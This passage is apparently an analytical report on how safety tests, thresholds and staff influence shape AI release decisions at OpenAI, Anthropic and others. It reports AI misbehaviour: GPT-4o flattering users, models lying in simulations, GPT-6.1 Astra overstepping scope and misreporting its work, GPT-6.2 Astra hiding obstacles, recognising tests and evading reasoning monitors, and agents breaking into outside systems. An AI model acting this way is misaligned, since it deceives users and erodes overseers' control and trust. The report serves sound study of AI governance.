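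Outsiders can run a public test, so a manager has less to gain from hiding a bad result. If only the company can run a test, an employee who wants to make the result public may have to break a confidentiality agreement.

The same test can weaken staff when the model passes. Employees who still object have to explain why a standard they may have helped choose is no longer enough, and they can look as if they are inventing new conditions. A worry that nobody has measured is also easy to set aside when other worries have scores. *Alignment and Safety Benchmarks are Cope, and Bring Complacency*, a post by edwardf8, a blogger new to the field, argues that companies use good safety scores to justify building ever more capable models. Its example is Claude Opus 4.6, which did well on alignment tests but lied in Andon Labs' simulation. The post gives no evidence about what happens in meetings inside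 companies, and interviews are a better source for that.

### What staff told interviewers

The closest research concerns ethics and "responsible AI" staff at technology companies in general. They mostly work on fairness, transparency and privacy, where thresholds are harder to agree on than for biological weapons. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the most constrained employees are probably missing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161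 studies of practitioners, including interviews, surveys and workshops. Nine researchers, five of them at Microsoft Research, wrote the review.

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said a lack of suitable metrics was one of their biggest problems. Their employers judged work by clicks, new users and revenue, and staff who prevented a harm had nothing comparable to show for it. Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern who had worked at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to prove that the harm from the company's products would cost more money than slowing them down, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Another interviewee had heard early on that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main metrics.

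An agreed public standard could help internal safety staff. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended fairness tests to engineers, who asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" He often had no answer, because neither the law nor the research set a threshold. The engineers seemed willing to meet a target, though they might have stopped working on fairness once they reached it. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees wanted outside experts to help define benchmarks before deployment.

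Test results have also helped to create safety teams. Rakova and colleagues heard about several cases in which a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed. The volunteers did this on top of their normal jobs, sometimes at risk to their careers. These cases are the best evidence in these studies that a finding can strengthen safety staff, although the findings came from the volunteers' own investigations and not from a public benchmark.

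The interviews also support the worry that metrics can mislead. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees considered bad metrics a bigger threat than having none. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and "launch metrics". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

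Launch dates were a problem in all these studies. Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when any serious recommendation meant a delay. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had better experiences when they were involved from the design stage. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president would support the team if it interfered with a launch. More than 120 of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. The figure counts studies rather than companies, but it is unlikely to reflect only a few people's complaints.

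Conditions have improved in some ways, though launch dates probably create about as much pressure as before. Deng and colleagues found that studies published since 2023 describe more specialist jobs and more regular testing, and that some employees' performance targets now include documenting evaluations. Companies that build the most capable models also have written thresholds and named decision-makers, which many of the interviewees lacked.

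### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI gave good test scores more weight than its testers' unease and released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

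OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch the update. Before launch, the update did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, and people seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about tone and style. Nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during this testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

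OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch it because users had reacted well. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and the A/B test overrule the "vibe checks", OpenAI's informal name for the testers' impressions. That is fair, but the scores would have deserved more weight if any of them had measured sycophancy. How far a passed test should reassure anyone depends on how often a faulty model would pass it:

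odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × P(pass | fault) / P(pass | no fault)

Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 31% chance of being faulty. If the automated tests catch four faults out of five and pass every sound update, a pass lowers that chance to about 8%, and launching might be defensible. But if the tests don't measure the fault, faulty and sound updates pass equally often, and the chance stays at 31%.

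The A/B test was misleading. The update had added a training reward for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI later concluded that this had probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI used the same kind of feedback to judge the model in the A/B test, so a flattering model was likely to do well.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues had used a public test of sycophancy that measured a model's willingness to disagree with the user. OpenAI had its own research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a model, but none of this work was part of the launch process. The public test might have missed the fault, because a model can correct a user's mistakes and still encourage their anger. But if the model had scored poorly, the testers would at least have had a name for what they had noticed and a number to compare with the A/B results.

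Hardy and colleagues' interviewees had said that a good score was not enough to clear a model for release, but in this case it was. The people with doubts had no test scores to support their concerns.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Previously, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception had mainly tracked progress. OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when an A/B test looked good.

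This rule makes testers' unease a formal part of the decision, which strengthens their position. But it does not specify how much unease is enough or who decides, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken it. The company could strengthen the rule with little effort by requiring whoever approves a launch to first answer each tester's objection in writing.

### One week to test the original GPT-4o

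GPT-4o's first release, in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a story that the Sun Journal republished, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Testers completed them in a single week, despite complaints. Fortune (2024), also citing people familiar with the situation, reported that the tests took nine days.

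A representative of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. The team had prepared by rehearsing the tests and lining up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to review the results. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

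The framework gave staff tests to run and a group to report to, but no control over the launch date. It probably did help them secure a fallback plan. In April, the representative and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

A plan like this makes a company much more likely to act on a bad result, because it can still launch with the earlier version. Staff could ask for one before any major release. It works only if the earlier version is safe and good enough to sell, and it may make leaders less willing to move the date. This plan was never tested, since employees had expected the model to pass and OpenAI launched it on schedule.

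### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before their first release, a stronger check than a framework. According to Microsoft, the companies established the board's procedures in 2021, agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this to a New Yorker investigation, which also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft has said that the board reviewed GPT-4, which could still be true if the review came after the Indian test and before the wider release. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had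 tested its chatbot in India.

In these accounts, the process failed when Microsoft, which had access to the model, went ahead without the review. None of them mentions a bad score that Microsoft ignored. A better benchmark would not have helped, because the people who could have used it to object were not part of the decision. A review board needs some practical control over the model, such as the power to withhold the access a product team needs to deploy it.

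OpenAI's directors could not easily correct this because they did not know about it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman did not tell them about the Indian test. It also reports that in winter 2022 he told them the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial improvements to GPT-4, but that one director, Helen Toner, later learned it had approved only one. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati said in a recorded deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the joint board's review.

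TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment, which had missed its review, as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023. The dismissal came too late to affect the test, and Altman soon returned.

### Vetoes, access to the board and whistleblowing

Safety staff would depend less on persuasion if they could block a launch. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed how to organise this work. Several groups recommended a veto that employees, internal committees, investors and directors could use, and that nobody could overrule for other reasons. A company that gave every employee this veto might never launch anything. A narrower version would let one senior safety officer block a release until the board had heard the case.

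*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 companies' published frameworks and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described a similar position in detail. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could have a powerful safety officer and still score badly.

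A veto also puts its holder under pressure. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started the ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who had to report a serious problem just before a launch, without any protection. He thought people in such jobs were often too junior to make the decision. A threshold agreed in advance would ease the pressure, since the employee would only have to report that the model had crossed it.

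The events at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 show why access to the board matters. Directors who hear about safety reviews only from the chief executive cannot tell when one has not taken place. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now delay a release, but it needs complete and timely test results to use that power well. The company could easily send the results to the committee and the chief executive at the same time.

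Staff who fail to persuade anyone at their company can raise their concerns elsewhere. In June 2024, shortly after the rushed tests of GPT-4o, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements that stopped them from warning the public and regulators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protection is generally weaker in the private sector, where most of these models are built.

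Whistleblowing often harms the person who does it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, and reporting harmed the careers of between 43% and 57%. Four of the 30 received death threats. The cases were well documented rather than randomly sampled, and they probably leave out people whose employers quietly resolved their complaints. Even so, few employees would take such a risk over a borderline test result. Public tests help because outsiders can sometimes reproduce the result on the released model, without anyone having to leak it.

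### Resignations and the departures of 2026

Experienced researchers are hard to replace, so the possibility that they will resign gives them some influence. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Freedman works outside OpenAI, and the article cites no employee who had threatened to leave, so this is an informed guess about the company's motives.

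The article lists four recent departures.

| Person | Position at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, and formerly head of mission alignment |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of AI safety teams |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics, for less than a year |

With these departures, OpenAI lost several people with experience of safety work during a year in which its models were causing serious incidents. That alone could weaken the staff who remain. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers relied heavily on personal relationships with product teams, and that frequent reorganisations broke those relationships and made it harder to learn what colleagues had already tried. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. In 2024 it moved the members of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling far more capable future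 systems, to other parts of the company. Later that year, according to Fortune, it did the same with the AGI Readiness team led by Miles Brundage.

Axios gives no reasons for the departures, so they do not show that anyone resigned in protest or that OpenAI had overruled a test result. Senior people at AI companies also leave for better offers, to start companies or because they are tired, and these four had different jobs. All four left before OpenAI announced the pause, so they cannot have been reacting to it.

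Two earlier resignations are better evidence because the people who left explained why or described the conditions they had worked in. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet launch dates. Neither identified a particular test that should have stopped a launch. Outsiders could have checked such a claim much more easily than these general criticisms.

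The record includes hires as well as departures. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness, TechCrunch reported. The disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team came less than six months later.

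## Releases delayed or cancelled after a company's own tests

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept several models from the public or limited their use, usually citing their own evidence. Some of these decisions were clearly linked to a test, but others may not have been. OpenAI lost several senior safety staff that year, but in September it also cancelled a model because its behaviour was not good enough.

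| Model | Test or threshold | Decision | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No formal threshold for hacking | Access restricted in April | About two months | A safer version, released in June |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Development and release slowed from 7 August | 27 days until launch | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | None known | Kept inside the company | No release planned in August | – |
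| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within its permissions and reporting honestly on its work | Cancelled on 28 September | Permanent | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later |
| New Anthropic models | Filters against misuse below the company's standard | Delay announced on 30 November | Six weeks, possibly longer | Review due in January |

### Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally. When the company launched Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier, its policy had no formal threshold for cyber abilities, so its officers probably used their own judgement in restricting Mythos Preview. They could not have learned much from Cybench, because Opus 4.6 had already saturated it.

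Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". New protections therefore seem to have ended the restriction, and nothing suggests that later tests found the model less capable.

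### The August hold on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put Astra on hold within days of its own tests. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded from recent internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which contained no scores. Government agencies and AI safety organisations were to test the model later, so their results cannot have prompted the hold.

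"Cannot rule out" is a lower standard of proof than the framework's own definition, which describes what a Critical model can do. OpenAI had used the same reasoning in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. For a Critical model, the framework called for halting development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

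Axios described this slowdown as required by the framework. Whether it was enough depends on when OpenAI finished defining the safeguards. OpenAI said that by 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, but it did not say when it had defined them. If it did so after 7 August, some of Astra's training continued for a few days when the framework, read strictly, required it to stop. OpenAI could reply that it had no duty to halt training because it had not yet found the model to be Critical.

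The two-week pause in training that summer had a different cause, the break-in at Hugging Face, according to both Fortune (2026) and OpenAI. OpenAI did not discover the break-in until a week after it happened. It used the pause to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. The test results led OpenAI to hold Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements and to monitor Astra whenever it used tools. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, apparently because of both the break-in and the tests. It restarted the largest on 28 August and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

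OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and published some of the evidence. On ExploitBench, where Astra had a full score, OpenAI reported a score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a similar test, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Neither result could establish the rating, because in both tests the model attacks known flaws, while one of the two ways to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

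Other evidence came closer to that definition. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench used 20 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In the process, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It wrote one attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These were probably the most important tests, but outsiders know the least about them because OpenAI described them in only a few sentences.

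Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI announced the hold. OpenAI had not made its launch plans clear beforehand, so the test results may have delayed the release by less than that. By the launch, OpenAI was more certain that the model was dangerous, but it also had better protections. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share getting past the model's own refusals fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI also made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky.

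OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not quantify that phrase, so the decision to end the hold was harder to check than the decision to start it. OpenAI went ahead with the launch even though AISI had seen attacks on outside targets in its simulations. The hold involved more than a delay, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of Astra's checkpoints and stricter isolation alongside the new alignment tests for internal use.

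### Anthropic's Model 2

A week after OpenAI announced its hold, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model it called Model 2. The model seemed more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it had no current plans to release the model.

Anthropic probably did not cancel a planned release of Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. No test result is known to have counted against the model. Staff were also using it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, to write code, carry out long tasks and generate data, and keeping a model off the market does little to reduce the dangers of using it internally.

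In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, according to the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain said in a statement to CNN that the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done (*‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’*, CNN story in Egypt Independent, 2026).

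Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A model that gives up easily rarely causes harm by going too far. If training makes it more persistent, it will more often meet a barrier, such as a refused permission, and have to either stop or find a way around it. It will also more often have to admit to the user that it could not finish.

The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework cover dangerous abilities, not behavioural faults like these. But in 2025, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception and poor reliability as possible reasons to block a launch. The cancellation is consistent with that promise, though Jain did not cite it to CNN.

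In the statement, Jain also did not name any test, score or outside evaluator, or compare the model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorisation. Barez wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI should obviously withhold the model, since nobody would debate whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

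Outsiders can check a car's brakes against a public standard, but only OpenAI knew what standard the model had to meet and how far short it fell. A system card normally comes out with a model, so when OpenAI cancelled the launch, it no longer had the usual occasion to publish the scores. Employees who want to stop a later model's release can cite this cancellation, but without the scores they can't easily show that the new model is as bad.

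### Why GPT-6.2 Astra was different

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, although it had a fault similar to one of the two that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, greatly reduce these omissions.

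Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that the model was "twice as likely" to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline leaves the comparison unclear. The phrase also omits the starting rate, and a rise from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 20% to 40%.

| Question | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did it stay within its permissions? | Below OpenAI's bar | Fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks |
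| Did it report honestly on its work? | Below OpenAI's bar | Omitted obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests |
| Did OpenAI announce a remedy? | No, it cancelled the model | Extra instructions in Codex |
| Did OpenAI release it? | No | Yes |

OpenAI cannot have had a rule that a new model must never be worse than the one before. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card's main findings, which include several other setbacks. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both new models were also easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

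The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible for a model that recognises tests more often, but it doesn't show how much worse the model behaves in real use.

Jain's use of the word "bar" suggests that OpenAI may instead have a minimum standard for each kind of behaviour, which GPT-6.2 Astra met and GPT-6.1 Astra did not. The decisions would then be consistent even though the later model got worse in one respect, but outsiders cannot confirm this without knowing the standards.

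OpenAI may also treat unauthorised action as more serious than incomplete reporting. This is reasonable, because a user can check whether the work is finished, but the owner of a system that the model breaks into has no warning. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on permissions than its predecessor, and OpenAI had a partial remedy for its reporting, though customers who run the model in other software may not use the same instructions. Still, a stricter standard for permissions, combined with a willingness to launch when a fault can be reduced, fits both decisions better than a rule against releasing any model that does worse than its predecessor.

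It would be much clearer whether OpenAI applied a fixed bar if it published GPT-6.1 Astra's score on a test called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the test. OpenAI could probably have run it on GPT-6.1 Astra too, because it also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, nine days after the cancellation. A fixed bar would be a more convincing explanation if GPT-6.1 Astra did much worse than GPT-6.2, which was released in November. If the two scored about the same, something else must explain why OpenAI cancelled one and released the other.

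Outside testing led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra but did not stop its release. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and found that one early version, which lacked the public product's filters, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection. The fault was narrow and OpenAI could fix it before launch, which may not have been true of the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

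### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed a new model by six weeks so researchers could build protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes two reasons from Amodei's essay. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, and the company had limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

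The number of models affected is not entirely clear. Johnson describes one, but Amodei wrote of pausing "new frontier models" and pushing back "some model launches". The six-week delay is due to end around 11 January 2027, but Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by then.

This delay differs from the hold on Astra because Amodei attributes it to a failed safeguard, not a newly discovered ability. Johnson gives no figure for how many harmful requests the classifiers missed or how many they are allowed to miss at launch. Unless Anthropic publishes both numbers, readers in January will have to rely on its word that the classifiers have reached the standard.

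Amodei said that the outside evaluators METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. They could test the new classifiers before Amodei decides whether the classifiers are good enough. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. Neither measure is known to have caused the delay.

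### Competing explanations

The hold on Astra is the best evidence that a threshold can work. OpenAI defined the Critical level and its consequences before the model existed, announced within a day that Astra might have reached it, and stopped some valuable work. OpenAI wrote that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Companies can exaggerate their sacrifices, but the amount of engineering the hold required is evidence that it was a real burden.

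Incidents probably mattered at least as much. The Hugging Face break-in led to the two-week pause without any threshold, and OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the break-in, Fortune reported. OpenAI also seems to have become less tolerant of models that exceed their instructions. It released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, before it disclosed the break-in, although it acknowledged in the system card that the model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In late September, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar fault. By then it had disclosed the break-in and had just reported that its agents had targeted government websites in the United States and Australia.

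Incidents alone don't explain the timing. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems that summer, yet in August it maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had both an incident and a test result that its own framework treated as serious. Another difference is that in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause training. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted to slow down because of the break-in, and the threshold gave them a reason they could state publicly and apply to a particular model.

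OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, but no official is known to have requested the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. OpenAI still had a reason to look responsible, because the administration was designing a process for reviewing models before release.

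Axios noted that both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public in August. This could make them more cautious, because another break-in would frighten investors, or hastier, because investors also like new products. The share sale is a poor explanation for Anthropic's delay, which the company announced eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei gave a different commercial motive, which was to show that responsible practices are possible and use market-like pressure to spread them to competitors.

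The cost of waiting helps to explain why some of these decisions were possible. Roughly,

cost of waiting = weeks of delay × (weekly profit with the new model − weekly profit with the models already on sale)

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, so the second profit figure was probably close to the first. The wait for GPT-6.2 Astra was also short. SecureBio had a version four weeks after the cancellation, and customers got the model about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched. OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that it released GPT-6.1 Terra, from the same generation as the cancelled model, on 26 October.

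The cancellation may have been a good decision even though OpenAI gave up little, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model it could not soon replace. Holding Astra in August was harder, because Astra was a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI had stopped its largest planned training run. Anthropic may face a harder choice in January if the classifiers are still inadequate and a competitor has released a better model. According to Johnson, Amodei has already suggested that Anthropic will not stand still while others pass it.

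## Keeping commitments in force: revised policies, laws and auditors

In January, Anthropic will decide whether its classifiers meet its launch standard, and it could also change the standard. Companies write most of the rules in their safety frameworks, so they can break a rule or rewrite it. Either may sometimes be reasonable, but a commitment is of little use to safety staff or outside critics if the company can easily drop it.

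### Safety reports that came late

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. At the White House in July 2023, it had promised to publish a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and limitations with every major release that advanced the state of the art. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), a Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still none. Google did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

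Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. It later published a longer technical report, which the Future of Life Institute used as a source on the company's outside testing. According to Nolan and Kahn, the 2023 pledge specified what a report should contain but not when it was due. Google could therefore argue that it had kept the pledge despite publishing weeks after the launch.

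xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card and did not answer Nolan's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked whether the results called for more safeguards. The card that xAI published on 20 August, more than a month after the launch, showed that this was a good question, because Grok 4 had far outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

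It is less clear that xAI broke a specific promise. It had not joined the White House pledge, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, which called for transparency about risk assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats the missing card as a failure to follow xAI's own framework, though that framework was still a draft and may not have covered Grok 4.

Leaders who know that a bad result will become public on launch day have a reason to deal with it beforehand. They lose that reason if the report can wait, although a late report does not mean that the tests were poor or that the company ignored them. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to meet "even their most basic safety and transparency commitments" were clearly releasing models too quickly.

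### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their promises

| Revision | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above "medium" risk, measured with safeguards in place | Models with High abilities need sufficient safeguards, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a similar system without them |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if it cannot make a model safe, whatever rivals do | Keep to the original commitment only with a substantial lead over rivals |
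| OpenAI, begun August 2026 | The April 2025 framework | No new framework known by early December, but stricter rules for training already apply |

OpenAI (2023) set limits on development and deployment according to a model's risk level. Fortune reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections. This part of the change was smaller than it sounds because, under the old policy, OpenAI measured risk after adding safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could already qualify for release if its protections were good enough.

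The clause on rivals was a larger change. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that last claim. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own protections can reduce it.

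*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken standards together. OpenAI's third condition offers some protection, because two companies cannot each have stronger safeguards than the other. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above those of a careless rival. The duty to announce an adjustment is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, since the first depends on OpenAI's own judgement.

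The same revision dropped persuasion from the list of abilities with thresholds. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which was death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead rely on its usage rules and investigate misuse. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "a sharper focus" with stronger requirements for safeguards. That description is fair for the risks OpenAI kept, but a high score on a persuasion test no longer triggered anything under the framework.

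Anthropic's change in February 2026 went further by removing the promise to pause development if the company thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* gives the company's reasons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, said the company had hoped its promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, but they had not. He also argued that if Anthropic stopped training while others continued, it would lose its credibility on risk.

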